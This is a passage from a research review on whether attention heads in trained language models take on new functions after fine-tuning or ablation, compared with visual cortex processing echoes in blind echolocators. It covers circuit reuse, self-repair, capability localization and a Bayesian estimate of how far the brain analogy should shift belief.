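Few studies come close to showing that an individual component acquired a new operation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looked for attention heads that belonged to a model's circuit after training for reasoning but not before, then set their output to zero to check that the reasoning depended on them. This can show that a head has a new role in a task, but it is weaker evidence that the head performs a new operation, because a head that did the same thing weakly before training would also have been missing from the first circuit. The paper describes the training as strengthening specific heads.

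*The heads hypothesis* (2021), a study of the language model BERT, found that heads in the final layers attended less to the marker between sentences after fine-tuning. Attention to this marker is thought to mean that a head is contributing nothing, so fine-tuning may have brought some unused heads into use. But this conclusion rests on attention patterns, which can also change because the input has changed.

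*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024), by contrast, reports that removing heads one at a time showed the fine-tuned network relied on several in its later layers. These heads had generic attention patterns, which the same heads in a network trained only on the task had not developed. The fine-tuned network was apparently using something its earlier training had produced.

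To show that a head has a new operation, researchers could give its old and new weights identical input, as Hu and colleagues did with neurons. If the head then selected different tokens or copied different information, they could put the old weights back into the fine-tuned model and check whether it got worse at the new skill. They would also need to know what the head did on more than one kind of text before fine-tuning, since a component can have different roles in different tasks without its weights changing.

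The best candidate comes from Jain and colleagues, who knew exactly how their original model worked because they had used a tool that converts a written program into the weights of a transformer. Their program counted the letter a, and the resulting model attended only to a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b. With a small learning rate, the model still attended to a's, as it did with a larger learning rate if the data contained the shortcut. The attention pattern changed only when they combined the larger learning rate with data that had no shortcut.

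Whether that is new depends on how the operation is described, as it did for the ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. If the operation is "find one letter and count it", the model applied its old computation to a new input, but if it is "find every a", fine-tuning replaced that operation.

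## The same component in different tasks and after damage

Learning to echolocate takes weeks and presumably alters connections in the brain, much as fine-tuning alters a network's weights. But a component's role can also change while the weights stay fixed, because an attention head receives different signals when the instruction changes or when a researcher removes a head in an earlier layer.

### Two instructions, one set of facts

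Mohapatra and Bassett compared the same attention heads under two instructions about the same facts. Each prompt specified which of the links A→B, B→C and A→C were present in a small graph. Under one instruction, the model had to determine whether the path from A through B to C was complete, and under the other, whether the direct link A→C was present. The researchers used graphs for which the two questions have opposite answers, such as one with a complete path but no direct link. In each model they tracked three heads, labelled H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one site in the residual stream a few layers later, labelled Res.

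They took two measurements. The first is influence, the effect of one site on a later one:

I(i→j) = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

Each site has a direction along which its activity differs between the two instructions, and z is the activity along that direction, in standard deviations. The researchers pushed site i up and then down by δ = 2 standard deviations and let the rest of the network respond, which gave the values zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ at site j. An influence of 0.5 means that moving site i by one standard deviation moves site j by half a standard deviation.

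The second is importance, the effect of a site on the answer:

P(i) = m − mᵢ

Here m is again the margin between the correct and wrong answers, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model gives words before turning them into probabilities, and mᵢ is the margin after replacing site i's activity with its average. If the margin falls from 5 to 3, the importance is 2. A head can have a strong influence but no importance, for instance if it drives a later head that has no effect on the answer.

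In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-link question more than doubled H1's influence on H3, from 0.011 to 0.024. H1's influence on H2 changed from −0.015 to 0.001. These are large relative changes in very small effects. Even at 0.024, a push of one standard deviation at H1 moves H3 by about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

For four larger or differently built models, the researchers compared whole profiles. The six influence values among the four sites make up one profile, and the four importance values make up another. The change in a profile v between the two instructions is the angle

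θ = arccos[(v_path · v_direct) / (|v_path| |v_direct|)]

The angle is zero if every value changes by the same proportion, so it measures changes in the pattern, not overall size. The influence profile rotated more than the importance profile in all four models, though by less than one degree in Falcon-H1-7B. The last two columns exclude Res.

| Model | Extra rotation of influence | 95% interval | Influence, heads only | Importance, heads only |
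|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 25.5° to 34.8° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 5.4° to 26.4° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 3.5° to 48.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 0.1° to 3.5° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because Res dominates the importance profile. The residual stream carries the combined output of all the earlier layers, so replacing it does far more harm than replacing any one head. Res accounts for 97.8 to 99.95 per cent of the profile's squared length. At 97.8 per cent, a profile lies about 8.5° from one that consists of Res alone. If replacing Res lowers the margin under both instructions, two such profiles can therefore differ by at most about 17°, however important the individual heads are. In Gemma, the importance of Res fell from 8.0 to 3.3 logits when the instruction changed, yet the profile rotated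 by only about 4°.

Without Res, the difference between the two rotations is indistinguishable from zero in every model. The results therefore show that influence depends on the instruction, but they are weak evidence that influence depends on the instruction more than importance does.

### Switching the task from inside

In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett also kept the written instruction fixed, asking Gemma or Qwen whether fact 1 was true. Before layer 12, they added a vector equal to the average activity for instructions containing "fact 2" minus the average for those containing "fact 1". They calculated it from prompts in which both facts were present or both absent, so that it would reflect the question and not the answer.

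After the edit, each model switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept its answer on all 512 where they agreed. These counts include edits in both directions, from fact 1 to fact 2 and from fact 2 to fact 1. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The researchers then measured how far each head's output moved when a fact changed from absent to present. The table gives the average squared distance, before and after the edit from fact 1 to fact 2.

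| Head | Response to fact 1 | Response to fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

After the edit, Gemma's H3 responds to fact 2 about as strongly as it had responded to fact 1, so the label "responds to fact 1" would have to change. The result suggests the label "responds to whichever fact the model is checking", which would mean that the head did the same work on a different input. To confirm this, the researchers would have to show that H3 writes its output in the same direction for both facts, because the squared distance measures only the size of the response.

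Many heads besides H2 and H3 also shifted towards the other fact. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a shift towards that fact, the median head in roughly the last fifth of the layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. This may be why restoring either H2 or H3 to its original output, with the edit still in place, undid only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of the shift in the answer.

H3's response to H2 also changed. For each prompt, the researchers estimated how changes in H2's output affect H3, once with the edit and once without. They then swapped in H2's output from a prompt with a different fact and predicted H3's response. Using the estimate for the matching condition instead of the average of the two reduced the prediction error by 54 per cent in Gemma, but by only 5 per cent in Qwen. In versions fine-tuned on graph questions, the same change to H2's output produced a larger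 response in H3 when the fact could affect the answer. The squared response was 1.4 times as large in Gemma and 1.5 times as large in Qwen.

A fixed operation can produce such differences. The threshold function in the example of auditory input to V1 outputs zero for inputs up to 0.10 and x − 0.10 for larger inputs. Adding 0.02 to an input of 0.05 has no effect, while adding 0.02 to an input of 0.20 raises the output by 0.02. The influence is 0 in the first context and 1 in the second, although the function is the same. A component's influence therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its own operation, so a change in influence is weak evidence that the operation has changed.

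### Heads that keep their job

Other researchers have found attention heads that do recognisably the same job in different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the prompt describes Matthew and Robert at school, where Robert gives a ring to somebody, and the model has to name Matthew. In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

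The circuits work in similar ways. Some heads detect that a word has appeared before (Robert's name, or the object in the question). Others use this to direct the mover heads, which copy the word they attend to into the answer. In the name task, the directing heads are inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from Robert's name. In the colour task, a different set steers the movers towards the word to copy. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Nikankin and colleagues measured overlap in much the same way and found 18 per cent between text and image versions of a question.

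The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues adjusted these three heads and a fourth, which directly lowers the score of the word it attends to, so that they acted as they do in the name task. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the movers responded as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a stable role than the overlap, because the heads could do their usual job in a new task once they were aimed at the right words.

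Overlap alone can mean very little, because some parts of a model are needed for nearly every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five models, including both heads and whole layers of neurons. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with one tracing method, and by 5.4 points more with a second. Many of the shared components were whole layers of neurons. Merullo and colleagues traced only heads, and they point out that the circuit for the name task shares essentially no heads with a published circuit for comparing numbers, so the 78 per cent overlap they found is probably not just due to all-purpose heads.

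The circuit found for a task depends heavily on the tracing method. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23 per cent, while the first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to a task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a typical example.

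Yet Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found small sets of attention heads whose removal impairs one ability but hardly affects others. They switched off random groups of heads, measured accuracy on school mathematics problems each time, and used regression to identify which missing heads were associated with low scores. This took 100 tests of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 5,120 needed to find the best five heads by removing them one by one. They then removed the five heads with the largest estimated effects.

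| Model | Heads in total | Fall on maths problems | Fall on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 22.8 points | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 40.6 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 60.5 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 23.3 points | 0.2 |

Disabling the five heads found in Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its accuracy on simple multiple-choice arithmetic by 60 points. The large fall on maths problems therefore cannot be mainly due to slight losses of skill adding up over several steps. Two of the five heads accounted for most of that fall. An earlier study had independently found that one of these two attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

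The tasks separate cleanly partly because Bair and colleagues excluded the "universal heads" that the search also found. Removing one of these heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on writing code and 38 on the general tests. Li and Subramani's circuits would include such all-purpose parts, which may explain much of the disagreement. The five maths heads are also not enough for mathematics on their own, since models that kept only the task's own heads did poorly.

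A head can also take part in several tasks but produce different outputs in them. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of one type of head were the same under two ways of prompting for a task, and that these heads produced the same output both times. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that separate searches on different relations between words kept finding the same core of heads, which was also effective on relations other than the one used to find it. In that case, heads that looked specific to one relation partly belonged to a general mechanism for following the prompt.

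These findings are compatible with Mohapatra and Bassett's. A mover head has the same role in both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks if it is described as copying the word it attends to, but not if it is described as copying names. H3 also keeps its role if the description is general enough. The task mostly changes which information reaches a head and whether later components use its output.

### When other components make up for a loss

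Removing one component often changes how the rest of the network behaves, although all these removal tests assume that it does not. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. This often harmed the answer much less than the layer's own contribution suggested it would. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late layers of neurons that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. The title refers to the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, but the effect is usually called self-repair.

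The measurement relies on a distinction between direct and total effects. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit by itself, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect includes whatever later components do in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the answer's logit and ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

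Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models of several families while the models read ordinary text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and for the same head it varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They suggest that about 30 per cent of self-repair may come from the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so what remains is divided by a smaller number. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to enlarge the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though the other components' outputs are unchanged.

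Some of the rest may be equally passive. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds, so the output is 0.6. Removing the head removes its direct contribution of 1.0, but the output falls by only 0.6, so 0.4 appears to have been repaired. The neuron is following the same rule as before, and it subtracts nothing because the head no longer adds anything.

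Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then weakened or reversed this signal by degrees, on a scale λ that runs from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). At each step they measured the contribution E of later neurons and other directions to the verdict. A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would stay flat and then jump, whereas a standing opposition would follow a straight line:

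E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is negative if the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two other strengths fairly well.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the directions tested, though with only five strengths a gentle curve would look much like a line. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the share that opposes the signal may not be typical. They studied only this task and the name task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

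Two other 2026 studies support the idea of standing opposition but don't show that it explains everything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been removed. The effect appeared in five of seven model families and developed during training. If a layer cancels part of the previous layer's output, removing the previous layer also stops the cancellation. But the effect is absent from GPT-2, one of the models in which researchers first noticed self-repair, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

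Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into parts for the name task. The final harm H is

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution lost, R is the relief from heads that had been suppressing the answer, B is the net change in all other components and N is the effect of the final rescaling. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model made up 0.97 logits. Relief from suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51 and rescaling the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 could come from components that took on more work or from further opposition that the researchers had not classed as suppression, and the sum does not distinguish these.

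They also compared models of different sizes after a direct loss of 0.5 logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss made up | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the final margin | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression before any removal | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small model more than made up for the loss, while the large one mostly did not. The large model had less suppression to release, and its other heads also responded less. Models of another family showed the same trend. If it holds for other tasks, measuring a head's importance by removing it leads to a larger underestimate in small models than in large ones. Bair and colleagues report that abilities depend more heavily on a few heads in larger models, and weaker compensation might help explain this. However, performance on maths problems fell less in their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in their 7-billion-parameter one.

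Compensation also occurs after partial damage. Gupta and colleagues deliberately stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### Repair within a run and recovery after a lesion

Self-repair is a very different process from a patient regaining a skill after a stroke. The patient's recovery usually takes weeks or months, during which the patient practises and connections in the brain change. Self-repair happens during a single pass through the network, before any weight could change, and it disappears as soon as the researcher puts the component back. The network learns nothing from the damage, so it will respond the same way if the same input and damage occur again.

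Permanently removing a component and then continuing training would be a closer match for recovery, but none of these studies did that. The closest match for self-repair in a brain is whatever happens in the first moments after researchers cool or stimulate a patch of cortex. If other areas compensate that quickly, the lack of a deficit would not prove that the patch was doing nothing.

In both cases, though, what looks like a replacement was often already there. The mouse neurons that seemed to take over a whisker from a destroyed patch of cortex had already responded weakly to that whisker, and Ahmad and colleagues' opposing neurons were also active before any damage. But the mouse neurons changed only after the mice had to depend on the whisker, whereas the network's response depends only on the current input.

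Backup can also make important heads harder to identify. Bair and colleagues' regression assumes that the effect of removing several heads is the sum of the effects of removing each one. If two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing one does little harm but removing both does a lot. A method that treats this interaction as noise may underestimate the pair's importance.

### Heads that get in the way

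Rushing and Nanda's overcorrected heads and Merullo and colleagues' misdirected inhibition heads suggest that a model might do better without some of its heads. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for such heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters each. For each task, they removed each head on its own, shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on new questions.

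Accuracy rose in all 12 pairings of model and task. The largest gain was in SmolLM3's arithmetic, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points in arithmetic and 5.2 in writing code, and the other nine gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points. A gain of 13 points on 1,000 new arithmetic questions is far too large to be chance, but some of the smaller gains could be. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points in writing code, for example, amounts to eight more correct programs out of 500.

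Why would training leave a harmful head in place? Nguyen and colleagues propose that tasks can conflict, and they prove that this can happen in a very simple attention model. Let U, V and W each be 1 or −1 at random. Task A supplies U and V, and the right answer is bV. Task B supplies U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW. So the model should ignore U in task A and multiply it by a in task B, but in this simple setting it has no way to use a different weight in each. If it gives U a weight of p and gets everything else right, the average squared errors are

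A: p² and B: (a − p)²

The total error is smallest at p = a/2. With a = 2, each task then has an error of 1. Training can concentrate the weight on U in one head. Removing that head sets p to zero, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

The head performs one operation that helps with one task and harms another, so it is neither faulty nor redundant. The proof shows that successful training can produce such a head, but not that this happened in SmolLM3, and a real model can often identify the task from the prompt. It would be useful to check which tasks get worse when the three arithmetic heads are removed.

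### Heads that only look relevant

Many descriptions of attention heads begin with what the heads attend to. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this can mislead. People and 17 language models completed sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the people's scalps and looked for heads that distinguished the eight types of sequence in a similar way. They compared patterns in the same way that other researchers have compared blind and sighted brains.

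Many of the heads most like the human recordings were either repetition heads, which attended to the repeated items, or novelty heads, which attended to the item that occurred only once. Novelty heads seemed especially convincing because they attended to roughly the same places as people did, with an average correlation of 0.37 and a positive correlation in all 17 models.

The researchers then removed heads in order of how closely they matched each profile. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best matched the novelty profile, about 16 per cent of all heads, lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent. Removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent. Across the 17 models, removing the 30 per cent of heads that best matched the novelty profile left accuracy 14 points higher than removing the same number at random. Removing the 12.5 per cent of heads that activation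 patching had identified as most important lowered accuracy by 43 points more than random removal did.

On seven of eight further tasks, including retrieval and working out who a pronoun refers to, removing Llama's novelty heads again did less harm than removing random heads. On the eighth, it did about the same amount of harm.

The removed heads may still contribute to the task even though removing random heads did more harm, since a random set will usually include some of the few heads that the task depends on. The profile was also loose. On average, 47 per cent of the heads in a model met the researchers' threshold for matching it, so it did not single out a specialised group. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that other heads may have compensated for the missing ones, and that they did not choose the random heads from the same layers. Matching the layers would have made the comparison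 fairer, because removing heads may do less harm in some layers than in others.

The repetition heads mattered somewhat more. Removing 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A classifier could still identify the type of sequence perfectly from the activity of later heads, so the model did not need the repetition heads to recognise the pattern.

The match with human gaze also has a simple explanation. In five of the eight types of sequence, the item that occurs only once is also the right answer, and the match was concentrated in those five. The heads identified by activation patching attended to the same item in those sequences. Therefore, some heads that attend to the answer are essential and others are nearly dispensable, and their attention patterns can't be used to tell them apart.

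## Whether the brain findings carry over to trained networks

Anyone who has read about blind echolocators may expect the parts of a trained network to change jobs easily too. Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. In blind expert echolocators, visual cortex takes on the processing of echoes.
2. This shows that learned circuitry easily takes on new work.
3. Trained networks share the property that makes this possible.
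4. Therefore the components of trained networks also take on new work easily.

The claim that echolocation rewires the brain is popular. Nield (2026) makes it in a headline, *Humans Can Echolocate, And It Changes The Wiring of The Brain*. *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), a news item from Makin's institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, lists it among the most common examples of supposed rewiring. The item also gives Makin and Krakauer's opposing view that the brain is learning to use abilities it already had.

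Few people seem to have defended all four steps in print. The best-known arguments for a link between brains and networks are about how both learn.

### One learning algorithm

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, runs the same basic algorithm, and that its areas differ mainly in what they connect to. The computer scientist Andrew Ng saw the idea as a reason to expect progress in AI. In his slides *Deep Learning*, Ng (2013) calls it the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis and supports it with two experiments that sent signals from the eyes to other parts of an animal's cortex. Roe and colleagues (1992) sent them to auditory cortex, as Sharma's work on ferrets later did, and Métin and Frost (1989) sent them to the area for touch. According to Ng, both areas learned to see.

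The slides add evidence from computing. A method called sparse coding takes small patches of photographs, each 14 by 14 pixels, and looks for a set of patterns φ from which it can rebuild any patch x using only a few at a time:

x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ, with most of the aⱼ equal to zero

Sparse coding approximates an image patch as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns. One patch in the slides is roughly 0.8φ₃₆ + 0.3φ₄₂ + 0.5φ₆₃, where each φ is a pattern. The method isn't designed to look for edges, yet nearly all the patterns it finds are edges, much like those that V1 neurons respond to most strongly. Other researchers applied sparse coding to sound and also obtained a set of patterns. This is good evidence that one simple rule can produce different detectors from different data.

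The slides do not mention blindness or echolocation. In later teaching, Ng has used human echolocation as an example of people learning to use an unusual input, but without referring to visual cortex. Ng has also said he does not know whether the brain uses one algorithm or a small handful, and he doubts that anyone knows what the algorithm is.

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" goes further. It argues that genes supply a learning system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, rather than specialised circuits for particular mental tasks, and that experience supplies nearly everything else. Cannell's evidence includes the ferrets, a device that lets blind people sense a camera's image through the tongue, and the 2011 scans by Thaler and colleagues. Echolocation matters particularly to Cannell because it requires a person to coordinate clicking and listening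 with very precise timing. A rule that adjusted each connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins could hardly achieve this, so Cannell infers that the brain optimises itself as a whole, which would make it more like an artificial network in training.

That is a lot to conclude from the 2011 study. The two blind men lay still and listened to recordings, so the scans did not capture any coordination between clicking and hearing. Both men had also learned to echolocate years or decades before they were scanned. But the success of general training methods in AI since 2015 has made it more plausible that a simple learning rule can produce a wide range of abilities, which is another part of Cannell's case.

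Even if Cannell is right, a part that could have learned many jobs may not change jobs easily once it is trained. The essay describes general-purpose modules that slowly fill up with task-specific content. In the discussion that followed, Cannell added that damage to a module destroys what it has learned, and that retraining is slow. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2022) likewise uses the uniformity of the cortex to support a hypothesis about how the cortex acquires its abilities. That hypothesis doesn't settle how easily the cortex could later exchange those abilities for others.

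### From an echo response to easy reassignment

Researchers have only partly established that visual cortex comes to process echoes. V1 responds to echoes in practised echolocators, and in a few of them the response forms a map, but nobody has tested whether they need V1 to echolocate.

Scans of blind people at rest give a further reason for caution. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that measure how closely activity in two brain areas rises and falls together. Most find that visual cortex is less closely linked to auditory and touch cortex in blind people than in sighted people, and more closely linked to parts of the frontal lobe. One might expect stronger links with auditory and touch cortex if visual cortex were turning into a hearing or touch area. Whether people are resting or doing a task affects these measurements,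 and seems to affect the links with auditory and touch cortex most, so the finding does not rule out a stronger link during echolocation.

The echo responses give less support to the claim that *learned* circuitry is easily reassigned, because much of the circuitry had never learned to see. EB lost his eyes at 13 months, and some other expert echolocators were blind from birth. The ferrets were a day old when the researchers rerouted their fibres, so their auditory cortex had almost no experience of sound. These cases are more like training a fresh network on different data than fine-tuning a trained one. The best match for a trained network is somebody like LB, who could see until he was 14, and his response was weaker than EB's.

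V1's basic layout does not come entirely from learning. Xiao and colleagues describe scans of people born without eyes in which activity in V1 was still linked to activity in V2 and V3, roughly as expected from the retinotopic map. *Against cortical reorganisation* cites a study of fish that formed working visual circuits without neural activity during development.

Makin and Krakauer report that babies who have a stroke around the time of birth often recover poorly, and that most have lifelong disabilities. If cortex changed function easily, these babies should recover well, because healthy areas could take over from damaged ones at the age when the brain should be most adaptable. Their poor recovery counts against easy reassignment, although a stroke can also destroy the fibres that a replacement area would need.

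The better evidence for reassignment in blind people comes from language and mathematics. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's three conditions as a reasonable test of strict reorganisation. But they doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain why parts of visual cortex respond selectively to particular mental tasks, or respond more as a task gets harder. They may be right, though selectivity and difficulty are hard to separate. In one study, the same blind people did easy and hard versions of several tasks, and the occipital voxels that responded most to difficulty in one task tended to do so in the others. Xiao and colleagues point out that the study tested only for effects of difficulty, so those voxels could still have been doing something different in each task.

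### Learning in monkeys and in networks

Some recent evidence supports the claim that networks share the relevant property of brains. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) trained three monkeys to tell eight kinds of object apart, including elephants, cars and chairs. They then recorded from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area that helps recognise objects, in these monkeys and in three that had not learned the task.

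| Measure in IT cortex | Untrained monkeys | Trained monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Typical site's selectivity for objects | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| How strongly activity patterns group by object | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| Score of a decoder that names the object | 2.70 | 3.31 |

The researchers also trained artificial networks on the same objects, with stages of the networks matched to the monkeys' visual areas. When they used gradient descent, the standard training method, the stage matched to IT changed much as the monkeys' IT had. The models also predicted effects that the researchers had not yet looked for, such as more information about an object's position.

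The study compared different monkeys rather than recording from the same ones before and after training. There are only 20 ways to divide six monkeys into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation in the predicted direction would arise by chance one time in 20. The paper's small error ranges come from repeatedly sampling recording sites, which cannot make up for having so few animals.

The best recent evidence of a parallel between brains and networks is the match between monkeys and trained networks. If that match is real, both tend to make modest adjustments to a part that keeps its function. IT helped monkeys recognise objects before training and did so a little better afterwards, and the decoder's score in untrained monkeys was about four-fifths of its score in trained ones. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that most of the change in the model lay outside the stage matched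 to IT. It also notes that few researchers think the brain literally uses gradient descent.

### Where cortex and networks differ

Gradient descent can alter every weight in a network. After each batch of examples it changes a weight w by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

where L is the error and η is the learning rate. An adult brain has no such freedom, because the long fibres that connect its areas mostly stay where they are. Xiao and colleagues describe a study that found no significant difference between people blind from birth and sighted people in the overall pattern or strength of the connections between the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, and the cortex. The fibres running to visual cortex did show signs of poorer condition. If a lifetime without sight leaves this layout largely intact, a few months of clicking is unlikely to redraw it.

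A network should therefore be easier to reassign than a brain, but training may not use the freedom it has. Suppose the output is y = Σⱼ uⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is the signal from component j and uⱼ is the weight on it. Then

∂L/∂uⱼ = (∂L/∂y) hⱼ

If one component already supplies a useful signal of 1 and another supplies only 0.01, training changes the weight on the first component 100 times as fast as the weight on the second. The network therefore tends to make more use of the component that already suits the task, and the error may be nearly gone before the other has changed much. This may be one reason why fine-tuning often strengthens heads that were already performing the task.

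Another difference is that blindness deprives V1 of its main input, while a fine-tuned language model usually keeps receiving text. Makin and Krakauer describe a study by Rose and colleagues (2016) that followed individual cells in the visual cortex of mice while one eye was closed. The cells came to prefer the open eye, then returned to their old preference after the closed eye reopened. Nearly all the people in the ten-week echolocation study apparently had some sight, so they are a closer match for fine-tuning than the experts are. Their V1 response after training was much smaller than the experts' response.

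But receiving its old input does not fully protect a component from losing its old function. If the fine-tuning data never require that function, a change that ruins it does not increase the training loss. For this reason, a model fine-tuned only on reviews can get worse at translation, even though its input is still text.

Echoes also suit V1 unusually well, because V1's retinotopic map is already arranged by direction and an echolocator needs to know what lies in each direction. A comparable case in a network would be an attention head that copies matching words and turns out to be useful for copying matching bits. That would be little evidence of whether a word-copying head could learn to add numbers.

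Finally, the units being compared differ greatly in size. V1 contains more than a hundred million neurons, whereas an attention head in GPT-2 Small has about 197,000 weights and outputs 64 numbers for each position in the text. A large brain area can seem to change function when hardly any of its neurons have. For example, if 10 of 1,000 neurons respond to sound with a strength of 1 and the rest do not respond, the average response is 0.01. If those 10 come to respond ten times as strongly, the average rises to 0.1, and a scanner may register a new response even though the other 990 neurons have not changed. A finding about V1 is therefore more comparable to a finding about one or more layers than to one about a single head.

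Gradient descent's freedom makes reassignment more likely in a network than in a brain, but the network also keeps receiving its old inputs, which makes reassignment less likely. Nobody can say which system changes more easily overall without measuring both effects.

### How far the echo result should move a belief

Some rough arithmetic shows how much the echolocation scans should affect what somebody believes about networks. Let E be the finding that V1 responds to echoes in blind experts. Let B be the claim that brains easily reassign learned circuitry, and N the claim that trained networks do. Bayes' rule gives

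odds of B after E = odds of B before E × P(E | B) / P(E | not B)

The last ratio matters most. E is likely if B is true, but it is also fairly likely if B is false, because an old auditory input that had grown stronger would produce it too. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, someone who initially gave B a probability of 50 per cent should raise it to 60 per cent.

The result bears on networks only as far as brains and networks are alike. Suppose this person thinks N has a 60 per cent chance if B is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. Their belief in N was 50 per cent at the start, and now it is

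0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

All of these numbers are invented, so a set that favours the analogy is worth trying. In the last row, the person then learns of a network experiment whose result is four times as likely if N is false as if N is true.

| | Cautious figures | Generous figures |
|---|---|---|
| P(E) if B is true, and if it is false | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Belief in B after the scans | 60% | 75% |
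| P(N) if B is true, and if it is false | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Belief in N after the scans | 52% | 60% |
| Belief in N after the network experiment as well | 21% | 27% |

A person who had never heard of echolocation would end up at 20 per cent after the same experiment. The scans therefore make a difference of only one percentage point with the cautious figures and seven with the generous ones. The experiment would have mattered far more than the scans whichever way it had gone.

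Researchers who study brain development cannot rerun a person's life, so it often makes sense for them to rely on analogies with other species. Analogies are much less necessary for networks, because a researcher with the weights from before and after training can usually test whether an attention head's function has changed.

### What the brain work still offers

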